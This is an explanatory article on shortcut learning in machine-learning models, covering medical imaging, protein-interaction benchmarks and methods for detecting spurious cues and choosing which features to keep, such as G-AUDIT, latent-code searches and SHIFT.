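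A comparison with a much simpler predictor supports the shortcut explanation for a fall in accuracy within a subgroup, although the cases there could also be harder. Pathologists grade tumours by how abnormal the cells look. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that, for some biomarkers, this grade alone gave an accuracy of about 75%, compared with just over 80% for the networks. Much of what the networks appeared to find in the images was therefore already available from the pathologist's grade.

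MSI, unlike a hospital's marker, is part of the disease, and its link with BRAF may well hold at other hospitals. A network that relies on MSI could keep a good average score there and still be wrong about patients who have only one of the two. Those errors matter because the two biomarkers call for different treatments, as Dawood and colleagues explain in a passage quoted in The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'*. They think the networks could still help decide which patients to test first, but should not replace the molecular test.

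### Whether one method is better than another

When several methods can use the same shortcut, a comparison may mostly measure how well each one uses it. This happened with methods that use the amino acid sequences of two proteins to predict whether the proteins interact. Published accuracies were typically 95–99%. In *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) retrained six of these methods that use deep neural networks to find out why the scores were so high.

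To test methods that predict whether two proteins interact, researchers usually split protein pairs at random into training and test data, so most proteins appear in both, with different partners. In some datasets, most proteins also appear almost only in interacting pairs or almost only in non-interacting pairs. A method can then make predictions from how often each protein interacted in the training data and ignore whether the two proteins fit together.

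Bernett and colleagues calculated how far this would get a method on one popular dataset. In the test data, 87% of the interacting pairs and 86% of the others included a protein with a matching one-sided record. A method that got all of these right and guessed on the rest would have an accuracy of

0.865 + 0.135 / 2 = 93.25%

On another dataset, the same calculation gives 95.5%. Most of the retrained methods scored close to these values.

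Two experiments confirmed the explanation. First, Bernett and colleagues replaced the real interactions in the training data with random ones, but kept each protein's number of interactions about the same. This made the training data biologically meaningless, yet accuracy on the real test data fell only slightly. When they then divided the proteins so that those in the test data did not resemble those in the training data, all the methods performed at chance.

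The shortcut also hid how little the more elaborate methods added. On the larger datasets with the usual random split, some simple classifiers that used only protein sequence similarity did about as well as most of the deep networks. A new network could therefore set a record without being better at predicting the interactions of an unfamiliar protein.

Later work shows how the comparison changes on better data. Reim, Hartebrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction plateau*, used a dataset in which no protein appears in both training and test data and similar proteins are never divided between the two. Their seven main models ranged from a simple classifier to large networks, and none exceeded an accuracy of 0.65. Better descriptions of the proteins, taken from ESM-2, a network trained on a huge number of protein sequences, helped most.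 Two older methods that had scored 0.50 and 0.52 on this dataset rose to about 0.63 when Reim and colleagues adapted them to use these descriptions. Once the other networks had this input, differences in their design mattered much less.

### When a cue is worth using

A cue that stays reliable can be useful. At a company where uniforms match jobs as often as in the training photos, the colour classifier is right 95% of the time. Someone who expects the match to continue has good reason to use the classifier, though they would need to check now and then that the company hasn't changed its uniforms.

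*Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction* (Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri, 2026) compares a leading network for predicting which drugs bind to which proteins with a baseline that looks only at the protein. The baseline scores every drug by how often that protein appears in positive pairs. On an ordinary test, the baseline did about as well as the network. When each drug and protein appeared in roughly equal numbers of positive and negative pairs, the baseline fell almost to chance and the network's score also dropped sharply.

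Yet Ahmadian and colleagues accept that a protein's binding record can be informative, because some proteins do bind many drugs. They recommend using the balanced test alongside the ordinary one. The record is least useful for a protein with few known drugs, because a network that relies on it will predict that no new drug binds to that protein. It will miss the rare exceptions, which may be what a researcher is looking for.

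A cue can also be reliable nearly everywhere and still be of little use. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network that detects the tube may score well at any hospital that treats the condition this way, but it will miss undiagnosed patients. Similarly, the difference in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai and the NIH is real, but using it gives doctors no new information because they already know which hospital they work at.

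### Other reasons for a poor score

A model can do worse elsewhere without having used a shortcut, for example because the disease is rarer there. Suppose a model detects 90% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other scans. If 34% of patients have pneumonia, 82% of its alarms are correct. If only 1% have it, 8% of its alarms are correct, even though the model recognises pneumonia as well as before. The AUC does not depend on how common the disease is, so a difference in how common it is can't by itself explain the drops in the pneumonia and COVID-19 studies.

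A method may also score lower because its test cases are harder. Khang, Ho and colleagues give an invented example in *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* (2026). Method B is more accurate than method A on both easy cases (99% against 95%) and hard ones (60% against 50%). But if 90% of A's test cases are easy and 90% of B's are hard, A gets 905 out of 1,000 right and B only 639. Comparing them on the same cases would put B ahead.

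Labels and patients can also differ between hospitals. At Mount Sinai, a scan counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the NIH and Indiana used stricter standards. Many of Mount Sinai's patients were too ill to go to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's were outpatients. A network trained at Mount Sinai could lose accuracy in Indiana for these reasons alone. The five artificial sets of patients are better evidence of a shortcut because they all used the same hospitals and labels, and the drop nearly disappeared when the two hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia.

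## Finding the shortcuts in a dataset

A high score doesn't show which rule a network uses, so spurious cues have to be looked for directly. This means checking whether the data contain a cue that predicts the label and whether a given network relies on it. One network may use a cue that another network trained on the same data ignores. Most tests answer only one of these two questions.

### Deleting the object

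A simple first test is to delete whatever the network is supposed to recognise and train it on the rest of each image. If it then predicts the labels of new images better than chance, the rest of the image contains a usable cue.

In 2008, Lior Shamir tested face recognition datasets for shortcuts by cutting a small patch of background from each photo, with no face, hair or clothes in it, and training a classifier to identify the person from the patch. The classifier was right between 13.5% and 99% of the time, depending on the dataset, which is well above chance. This is probably because photographers often take all their pictures of one person in a single session, so the classifier can identify the person from the lighting or the wall.

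*Noise or Signal* (2020) reports a similar result for ImageNet images, which networks could classify from the background alone. How the object is deleted can affect the results of such tests. If a researcher blacks out a bird along its outline, a network can still use the outline. Blacking out a rectangle around the bird hides its shape but still reveals its position and rough size.

To find out whether networks trained on whole images use the background, *Noise or Signal* pastes objects onto new backgrounds. In one set of test images, the new background comes from another image of the same class. In the other, it comes from a random image. The measure of reliance is

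background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random backgrounds

Both sets contain traces of cutting and pasting, so these traces can't explain the gap. The equivalent test for the cooks and mechanics would be to swap their uniforms. A classifier that uses only colour would score 100% if everyone wore the usual colour for their job and 50% if the colours were random, a gap of 50 points. A classifier that uses the work being done would score 90% both times.

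The opposite control keeps the object and removes the background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places objects on plain black, plain white or random noise. A network that fails on these images may need the original background, or it may fail only because the new one is unfamiliar. Failure on all three backgrounds would be stronger evidence that the network needs the original background than failure on only one.

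Neither version can reveal a cue on the object itself, such as a cook's uniform. Both also need an outline or box for every object, which many datasets lack.

### Planting a known cue

Researchers can test a detection method by planting a cue and checking whether the method finds it. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues did this in *Data AUDIT* (2023), using 7,387 photos of skin lesions, each labelled malignant or benign. They added marks and distortions to some of the photos and varied how strongly these correlated with malignancy. Their method, which trains a network to recognise the added cue, detected it in 32 of 36 combinations. The four misses all involved very mild JPEG compression, which had almost no effect on the networks that predicted malignancy.

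Heavier compression had a large effect. The researchers trained networks on photos in which it was more common among malignant lesions, then reversed the link in the test photos. The AUC fell below 0.5, meaning that the networks ranked benign lesions as more suspicious than malignant ones.

Planted cues can also show which networks are most vulnerable to shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) added such cues to four common image datasets. Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and compare them all with one another, relied on the cues most, and convolutional networks relied on them least. Making larger adjustments to a network at each training step increased its reliance. If a test finds no shortcut with one network, another network may still learn one from the same dataset.

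Planted cues are often simpler than natural ones. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* avoids this problem by strengthening an existing link between age and a medical condition, without editing any images. From one collection of chest X-rays, it draws a training set in which patients with and without the condition differ in age by about a decade, and another in which their ages roughly match. A method that detects reliance on age should respond strongly to networks trained on the first set and hardly at all to those trained on the second.

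Someone who suspects a particular cue can add it to test images and see whether the predictions change. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* examined a skin cancer network whose training data contained coloured patches only in benign images. Inserting a patch next to a malignant lesion could change the prediction to benign. The dataset alone can't provide such direct evidence that the network uses the cue. Image generators can make subtler changes, and the resulting images are known as counterfactual images.

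### Holding out a whole source

When nobody suspects a particular cue, the next step is to train the model on data from all sources but one, such as all hospitals but one, and test it on the source left out. Repeating this for each source shows whether performance depends on something that differs between sources.

*Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* reports experiments on 13 datasets, including X-rays, CT scans, heart traces, written discharge summaries and recordings of lung sounds. Ordinary tests frequently overestimated performance, by up to 20% on average, because the networks had learned how the data were acquired. The paper also offers an estimate for researchers who have no outside data. It lowers the test score according to how far a network can exploit differences in acquisition, and the result is within 4% of the accuracy on outside data, on average.

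A drop in performance at the new source doesn't show which cue the model used, and differences in patients or labels can also cause one, as the pneumonia study showed. A shortcut may cause no drop if the sources share the cue, as in the COVID-19 datasets that DeGrave and colleagues examined.

The test is impossible if every positive image comes from one hospital and every negative image from another, because holding out either hospital leaves only one label to train on.

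### Heat maps and clusters of heat maps

Heat maps, like those that exposed the collar cue in CelebA, colour each part of an image by how much it contributed to the network's prediction. But a large dataset yields thousands of them, and someone who looks at only a few may miss a cue that appears in a small share of the images.

Sebastian Lapuschkin and others proposed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, in 2019. It produces a heat map for each image in a class and groups the maps by similarity. If the network usually recognises horses by their bodies but sometimes by a photographer's tag in the corner, the maps that highlight the corner should form a separate group. A person then has to look at each group and decide whether what it highlights is relevant to the task.

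*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested heat maps and two other types of explanation on networks trained to rely on planted cues. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, like a blurred background. Heat maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a cue when it did not.

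*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. Both papers evaluate explanations by comparing networks that rely on a cue with networks that don't. Someone investigating a real dataset usually has no second network to compare against, so explanations that succeed in these tests may not work in practice.

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not which properties of those parts mattered. If the map highlights a cook's jacket, the network may be using its colour, its cut or the flour on it. A heat map also cannot pinpoint a property of the whole photo, such as its brightness.

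Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, address the first difficulty by turning explanations into words. They work with sound recordings. Their method has four steps:

1. Mask short stretches of each recording to find out which ones most affect the classifier's answer.
2. Silence everything else and have six audio-language models describe what remains.
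3. Have a language model pick out the descriptions that recur within a class.
4. Keep those on which at least three of the six audio-language models agree.

The test of the method used five classifiers, each trained on recordings in which the target sound always occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter. Four of them did significantly worse on recordings without the accompanying sound, so they had learned a shortcut. The score of the classifier for liquids fell the most, from 0.847 to 0.579 without the accompanying female speech, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

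The method exposed three of the four shortcuts by listing "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking" among the descriptions. For the fourth, in which a classifier relied on wind to detect birds, it gave only "continuous sound", and a person would have to listen to the recordings to identify the sound as wind. The fifth classifier had not learned to use ticking clocks as a cue for dogs, and the method correctly reported nothing about clocks. Five cases are too few to estimate how often the method would succeed elsewhere, particularly because all the planted cues were easy to name.

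### Searching a latent code

Researchers can use an autoencoder to find cues without explaining a classifier. One network, the encoder, compresses each image into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and a second network, the decoder, reconstructs the image from it. A variational autoencoder adds some randomness to the code and keeps the numbers within a standard range. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) uses a version that also encourages each number to represent a separate property, such as brightness or position.

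Müller and colleagues train the autoencoder on the images without their labels, using codes of 10 or 32 numbers. They then use two methods to look for individual numbers that predict the label. The first compares each number's values across classes using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values for one class would have to move to match those for another. The second trains a linear classifier on the codes and adds up the sizes of the weights it gives each number.

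Once the most predictive numbers are known, the method changes one of them step by step in an image's code and decodes the result each time. A person looks at the row of reconstructed images to see what the number represents, then decides whether that is a core feature or a spurious cue.

That judgement is essential because core features also predict the label. Suppose that in the codes for the cooks and mechanics, one number is 1 for a white uniform and 0 for a blue one, and another is 1 if the work looks like cooking and 0 if it looks like repairs. The first averages 0.95 for cooks and 0.05 for mechanics, so its Wasserstein distance is 0.90. The second averages 0.90 and 0.10, so its distance is 0.80. Both would appear near the top of the list, and no one could tell from the distances alone which one the designers intended.

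Müller and colleagues tried the method on six datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. In each, a number that represented a spurious cue ranked among the top three on both measures. In a dataset of lemon images, the method revealed that close-ups tended to show bad lemons and more distant shots good ones, a cue that apparently nobody had reported before. In a collection of COVID-19 X-rays, the most predictive number by Wasserstein distance represented the patient's position.

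They also compared the method with heat maps. On the lemons, the maps highlighted brown patches for bad lemons and the background for good ones, which was at least a hint of the problem. On CelebA, they highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes. This looks reasonable for a network that predicts hair colour, and it doesn't show that hair colour is also correlated with gender in the photos.

The main limitation is that spurious cues and core features are correlated in the training data, so the autoencoder may represent both with one number. In the COVID-19 images, changing the number for position also changed the appearance of the lungs. Results also depend on the size of the code and other settings. A small mark, such as the metal token in Zech's X-rays, might not appear in the code at all, because leaving it out barely affects reconstruction quality. The method is probably better at finding large,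 continuous changes such as zoom, which heat maps tend to miss.

### Auditing the data before training

Many datasets come with records of how and from whom the data was collected, such as the hospital, the camera or the patient's age. An audit uses these records to identify possible shortcuts before anyone trains a model for the actual task. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool for such audits developed by Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The work has since appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* (ICT&health, *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*, 2026).

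G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute two scores. *Utility* is how much the attribute reveals about the label, measured by their mutual information:

MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*)

Here *A* is the attribute, *Y* is the label, H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the attribute. For the cooks and mechanics, the uncertainty about the job is 1 bit. Knowing the uniform's colour reduces it to 0.29 bits, so colour has a utility of 0.71, compared with 0.53 for the work.

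*Detectability* is how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. To measure it, researchers train a network to predict the attribute, apply it to images it hasn't seen, and calculate the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. An attribute is a likely shortcut if it scores highly on both measures and has no proper role in the task.

A network can seem to detect an attribute that isn't visible. Suppose the records show who works evenings, and most cooks do but few mechanics do. A network could guess the shift fairly well by recognising the cooks, even if nothing else in the photos depended on the time of day. Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated this with an invented attribute that was correlated with malignancy but had no effect on the lesion photos. Networks predicted it well above chance. When the researchers measured detectability separately for malignant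 and benign lesions, the apparent signal disappeared. G-AUDIT makes the same correction when the label affects the image, as a disease affects a scan.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, with malignancy as the label:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
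| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the original image size stand out, probably because they indicate the camera or clinic. The researchers resized all the images to the same dimensions before the test, so the network must have inferred the original size from other traces.

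In a balanced dataset, a cue with two values and a utility of 0.05 would match the label about 63% of the time. To find out how much harm such a cue could do, Drenkow and colleagues planted an easily visible cue with the same utility in the training images and reversed its link with the label in the test images. The AUC fell by about 0.2. They treat this as a rough upper limit, since a real cue may be harder to detect and its link with the label is unlikely to reverse completely.

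Pavlak and colleagues applied an earlier version of the audit to another collection of skin images, and it ranked the source of the data as the greatest concern. As ICT&health explains, one clinic mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer and the other was a general practice. The clinics used different cameras, and one regularly placed rulers next to lesions.

The tool also works on text and tables. In medical notes labelled for stigmatising language, the doctor's specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex for two of three tasks. An audit limited to legally protected characteristics would have missed the doctor's specialty. In intensive care records, some of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a missing temperature reading.

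G-AUDIT can only assess attributes that someone has recorded. Because it scores them one at a time, it could also miss two attributes that predict the label only in combination, like the first two values in the XOR problem. Its scores also don't distinguish shortcuts from attributes that belong to the task. Age, for example, has some utility in the skin images, but it is also a risk factor for skin cancer.

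*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines many detection methods in one program. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a trained encoder produces from images, so an auditor doesn't need access to the encoder's internals. However, the results describe the data only as that encoder represents them.

The program contains 20 detectors, most of which look for signs that the embeddings encode an attribute such as sex. Cajas and colleagues tested 12 of them on artificial embeddings in which two groups differed by a known amount. Three detectors always raised an alarm, even when the groups did not differ. Four never did, because they depend on training or predictions that the artificial data lacked. Only the other five were informative, so the recommended rule that at least seven of the 12 must raise an alarm amounts to requiring at least four of those five.

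This rule produced no false alarms. But when the groups differed by 0.2 standard deviations, only five of the 12 detectors responded. Three of these always respond, so the rule would miss a difference of that size.

The results on real chest X-rays are less decisive than the raw counts suggest. In one collection, six to eight of 13 detectors flagged the patient's sex, depending on the encoder. Without the three unreliable detectors, the count was three to five out of 10, and in a second collection it was two or three out of 10. Each encoder also produced the same pattern of alarms for age as for race, which Cajas and colleagues attribute to thresholds that hide differences between the two. Even a clear result wouldn't show that a classifier built on the embeddings uses the attribute.

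### Shortcut hull learning

Audits depend on recorded attributes, and clusters and latent codes depend on people recognising what they see. In 2025, a group at Tsinghua University published a method in *Nature Communications* that aims to avoid both limitations. They point out that an image has too many features to test one by one, since the number of possible features grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Changing a feature to see whether it matters can also change the right answer. For example, altering many small pieces of an object's outline also alters its overall shape.

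The group calls the smallest set of features that captures the shortcuts in a dataset its shortcut hull. To estimate it, they train a committee of networks with different built-in biases on the same data and look at what the learned features have in common. Suppose one network learns to tell the stars from the moons by location and another by size. Both solve the task, so the data don't require shape. If only the intended feature can solve a task, every network that succeeds must be using it, whatever its biases.

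The method becomes more accurate as the committee grows, but it needs members that really differ. The three types of network that Scimeca and colleagues tested all relied on colour over other features, so agreement among them wouldn't show that colour was the only usable feature or the intended one.

The researchers also built a test set without shortcuts to measure whether networks can perceive the overall structure of an image. It uses topological properties, which survive stretching and bending, such as whether a figure is all in one piece and how many holes it has. *TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) explains the advantage over ordinary shapes. A network can tell a circle from a square from the curve of a short piece of outline, but no short piece shows whether a long, winding figure is connected.

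Each image starts as a grid of points, with neighbouring points joined at random into a tree, a pattern with exactly one path between any two points. A 7 × 7 grid gives an image 29 pixels wide, and larger grids give harder images. The number of possible trees grows so quickly with grid size that a network can't memorise them.

Convolutional networks did better than transformers on the topological test set. Researchers had generally expected the opposite, because a transformer can compare distant parts of an image directly, while each layer of a convolutional network combines only nearby pixels. The result suggests that earlier tests measured which cues a network tends to use when several work, more than which cues it can learn. A network that relies on local detail in those tests may still be able to learn overall structure when no other cue works.

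Zhou and colleagues later gave the easiest images to seven models that accept both images and text, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each question had the same five options, two of which were never correct. The models scored between 12% and 33%, compared with 20% for random guessing, and their answers hardly depended on the image. o3 scored lowest and strongly favoured one of the two options that were never correct. Unlike the convolutional networks, these models had not been trained on the task, and newer models may do better.

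A set of rules can generate images with a known topology, but no such rules exist for images of cows or tumours. Shortcut hull learning is therefore more useful for comparing types of network than for certifying a medical dataset.

### Choosing a test

Some cues, such as a particular fineness of pattern, are spread across the whole image rather than found in one place or in the records. To test whether a network relies on such a pattern, researchers treat the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and remove one band of frequencies at a time. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a version that ranks the frequencies by their effect on the loss, then checks whether the network still works with only the top 5%. If it does, it may be relying on a narrow part of the image's content.

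*Do ImageNet-Trained Models Learn Shortcuts?* found that both convolutional networks and transformers learn such frequency shortcuts on ImageNet, which mostly correspond to textures. A network that uses them can do well on out-of-distribution tests that keep the textures, but the shortcuts make it generalise worse to artistic renditions of the same objects.

Another way to find cues that nobody suspects is to look at which examples a network gets wrong early in training. *Navigating Shortcuts* describes several such methods, which assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature and that some examples lack the shortcut. In the photos of cooks and mechanics, a network that had learned only colour would misclassify the 500 people in the less common uniform, and someone looking through those photos would soon notice the pattern. If every cook wore white and every mechanic blue,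 there would be no such errors. *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn, 2025) reports an automatic method for transformers that runs on consumer hardware and produced findings that were meaningful to human experts.

| Type of cue | First test | Follow-up | What the tests can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that someone can name, such as a ruler | Measure its utility and detectability, the latter within each label if the label affects the image | Add it to test images or remove it, and see whether the predictions change | Other cues that go with the same label |
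| One that nobody suspects | Delete the object, then hold out each source in turn | Cluster heat maps, search a latent code and inspect the examples that a network gets wrong early in training | Cues shared by every source, cues without exceptions and cues that people don't recognise |
| One spread over the whole image, such as zoom, blur or compression | Search a latent code for zoom and other large changes, and remove frequency bands to find fine patterns | Audit the camera and file records, then vary the suspected property in test images | Traces too faint for the latent code and absent from the records |

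## Deciding which features to keep

The tests above find features that predict the label, including both core features and spurious cues. To rebuild a dataset, someone has to decide which ones to keep. The training data can't determine this choice. In the star-and-moon pictures, for example, location and shape both predicted the label in every picture.

### Why the data leave the choice open

Exceptions to a cue don't settle the matter either. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1 and coloured red or green. Half come from one source and half from another, but nobody has recorded which. Shape and colour match the label in these proportions:

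| | Shape matches label | Shape doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Colour matches label | 63.75% | 21.25% |
| Colour doesn't match | 11.25% | 3.75% |

Two different processes would produce exactly these figures:

- Shape is the core feature and gives the right label 75% of the time in both sources. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other.
- Colour is the core feature and gives the right label 85% of the time in both sources. Shape matches the label 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other.

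A method that has only the digits and labels gets the same data in both cases, so it must reach the same conclusion, which will be wrong in one of them. Lin and colleagues prove that for any data of this kind, a different process with different core features could have produced the same data.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, call the missing information the underspecification gap. They trained several networks on the same data and penalised them for responding to the same changes in the input. Three networks trained this way to answer questions about photos gave the same answers to most questions while relying on different parts of the images. The method finds different features a network could rely on, but choosing among them still takes outside data, expertise or a rule of thumb.

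Ordinary training also determines which features a network keeps, partly at random. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The networks did equally well on test data from the training distribution but behaved differently on data from shifted distributions.

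Every method of rebuilding data therefore adds information that the data lack. Either a person supplies it explicitly, or it is implicit in the method's assumption about what shortcuts look like.

### Where the missing information can come from

A person can judge whether each feature belongs to the task, but only if they can recognise the feature and understand its role. Faint camera traces, for example, are too hard to recognise. A pathologist would probably keep signs of microsatellite instability because they are real biology, even though a network can use them as a shortcut for predicting BRAF mutations. People can also judge edited images instead of named features, or leave the selection to a network whose features they trust.

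A language model can do this work instead of a person. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of a negative word. It writes each pattern as a line of code that a program can run on any text. The program keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edits each remaining pattern out of some texts while preserving their meaning, to test whether the classifier's prediction changes.

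These edits confirmed that classifiers trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another use nine of ten patterns when built on BERT, an older language model, and six when built on its relative RoBERTa. The edits can show that a classifier uses a pattern, but not that it shouldn't. The first language model makes that judgement, because it is prompted for patterns that are not logically necessary for the task.

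Another criterion is stability, which means keeping the features whose link with the label is the same in every source. Lin and colleagues tested this criterion on their coloured digits with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that support the same best classifier in each source. They compared IRM with EIIL, which isn't given the sources. EIIL trains an ordinary network, assumes that this network has learned the shortcut, and uses its predictions to divide the data into artificial sources. In the test images, the spurious cue matched the label only 10% of the time.

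| Method | Knows the sources | Accuracy when shape is core | Accuracy when colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the core feature alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

IRM did well in both cases because the source records supplied the missing information. If the sources were not recorded, the time or place of collection can sometimes replace them, and Lin and colleagues work out when this works.

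Ravuru and Srivastava point out that checking whether a feature is stable across datasets exposes a shortcut only if at least one dataset lacks it, which is rare when annotators have followed the same procedure. One such shortcut is the word "never" in MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, where it makes a contradiction more likely, with an odds ratio of 2.86.

A core feature can also be less stable than a shortcut. Suppose a model labels photos of cooks and mechanics, and the core feature is the work each person is doing. One company's photos are sharp and another's are blurred, so this feature gives the right label 95% of the time in the first company's photos and 80% in the second's. If uniform colour matches the label 90% of the time in both, the stability rule will keep uniform colour and discard the core feature.

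Other methods rely on a proxy, a property that shortcuts often have. Each common proxy has a counterexample:

- **Shortcuts are more strongly tied to the label.** EIIL in effect assumes this. It holds for the digits when shape is core, but when colour is core, EIIL discards the right feature and scores far below chance.
- **Shortcuts are simpler.** Colour is simpler than shape, but Teney and colleagues note that it can be sensible to prioritise colour or texture over shape when recognising traffic signs or outlining structures in medical images.
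- **Shortcuts are smaller.** This fits a metal token on an X-ray. In Waterbirds, however, the background usually covers more of the image than the bird does, so deleting whatever is small would delete the bird.

### SHIFT

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed a method called SHIFT for letting a person choose among a language model's own features. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal values, *x*, as a sum:

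*x* = *f*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b* + ε

Each *v* is a fixed direction that represents one feature, each *f* is how active that feature is, *b* is a constant, and ε is the remaining error. Training penalises both the error and the total activity, so only a few features are active at a time. This makes them easier to interpret than the model's individual neurons. Volunteers rated the interpretability of the features most relevant to the task below at 81.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 36.0 for neurons.

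SHIFT takes a classifier built on the language model and proceeds in four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature's activity were zero, and keep a list of the influential features.
2. Have a person read the passages that activate each listed feature most strongly, and judge whether it has to do with the task.
3. Set the activity of the unrelated features to zero.
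4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data without those features.

Marks and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to tell professors from nurses in Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The classifier used Pythia-70M, a small language model, and had 67 influential features. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant.

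| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

No statistical method could have distinguished gender from profession in this training data, so the improvement came from the researchers' judgement. Their choices worked at least as well as an automatic selection that used gender labels from the balanced data.

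The experiment is a weak test of SHIFT, though, because these biographies indicate gender mostly through a few words. Deleting the pronouns and gendered titles before training, without any sparse autoencoder, gives 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% on the worst group. This is as good as SHIFT with retraining, although the classifier reads an earlier layer of Pythia. At the layer that Marks and colleagues used, word deletion gives 86.5%. SHIFT may also have worked mostly by deleting words indirectly, since removing just ten features at the model's input layer gives 85.6%.

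Word deletion requires someone to suspect the cue first, whereas SHIFT could reveal a cue that nobody had noticed. But the Bias in Bios experiment doesn't test this advantage, because the researchers chose gender as the cue themselves.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, extended the test to Amazon reviews and to a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. They measure how much of the possible improvement a deletion achieves:

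score = (accuracy after deletion − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

By this measure, SHIFT without retraining scored 0.86 in the original experiment.

Karvonen and colleagues also replaced the human judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with human ratings was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. It tended to rate related features as unrelated, which would make SHIFT delete core features. A faster version skips the judge and picks the features that best predict the cue, but requires labels for it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, includes this faster version. Because the cue is already known, this test measures how cleanly an autoencoder isolates it, but not whether a person would have spotted it.

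SHIFT also leaves in place the error term ε, which accounted for 1–15% of the variation in Pythia's internal values. A cue could survive in ε, where no one can read it.

### Whether features can be separated at all

A person can keep one feature and delete another only if the method has separated them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning from unlabelled data can't guarantee this separation without further assumptions.

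Suppose images vary in size, *s*, and brightness, *b*, which are independent and both follow a standard bell curve. One encoder might produce the latent code (*s*, *b*). Another might produce

*u* = (*s* + *b*) / √2 and *v* = (*s* − *b*) / √2

The numbers *u* and *v* are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and a suitable decoder can turn them back into the same images. But changing *u* alone changes both size and brightness. The images give no basis for preferring the first code to the second. The theorem shows that for any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution, not just bell curves, there are infinitely many equally good codes in which every number depends on every factor.

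Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven datasets. The method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. The method and the strength of its main setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. The theorem doesn't rule out success on real images, which may have a helpful structure, but a method has to assume the right structure to exploit it.

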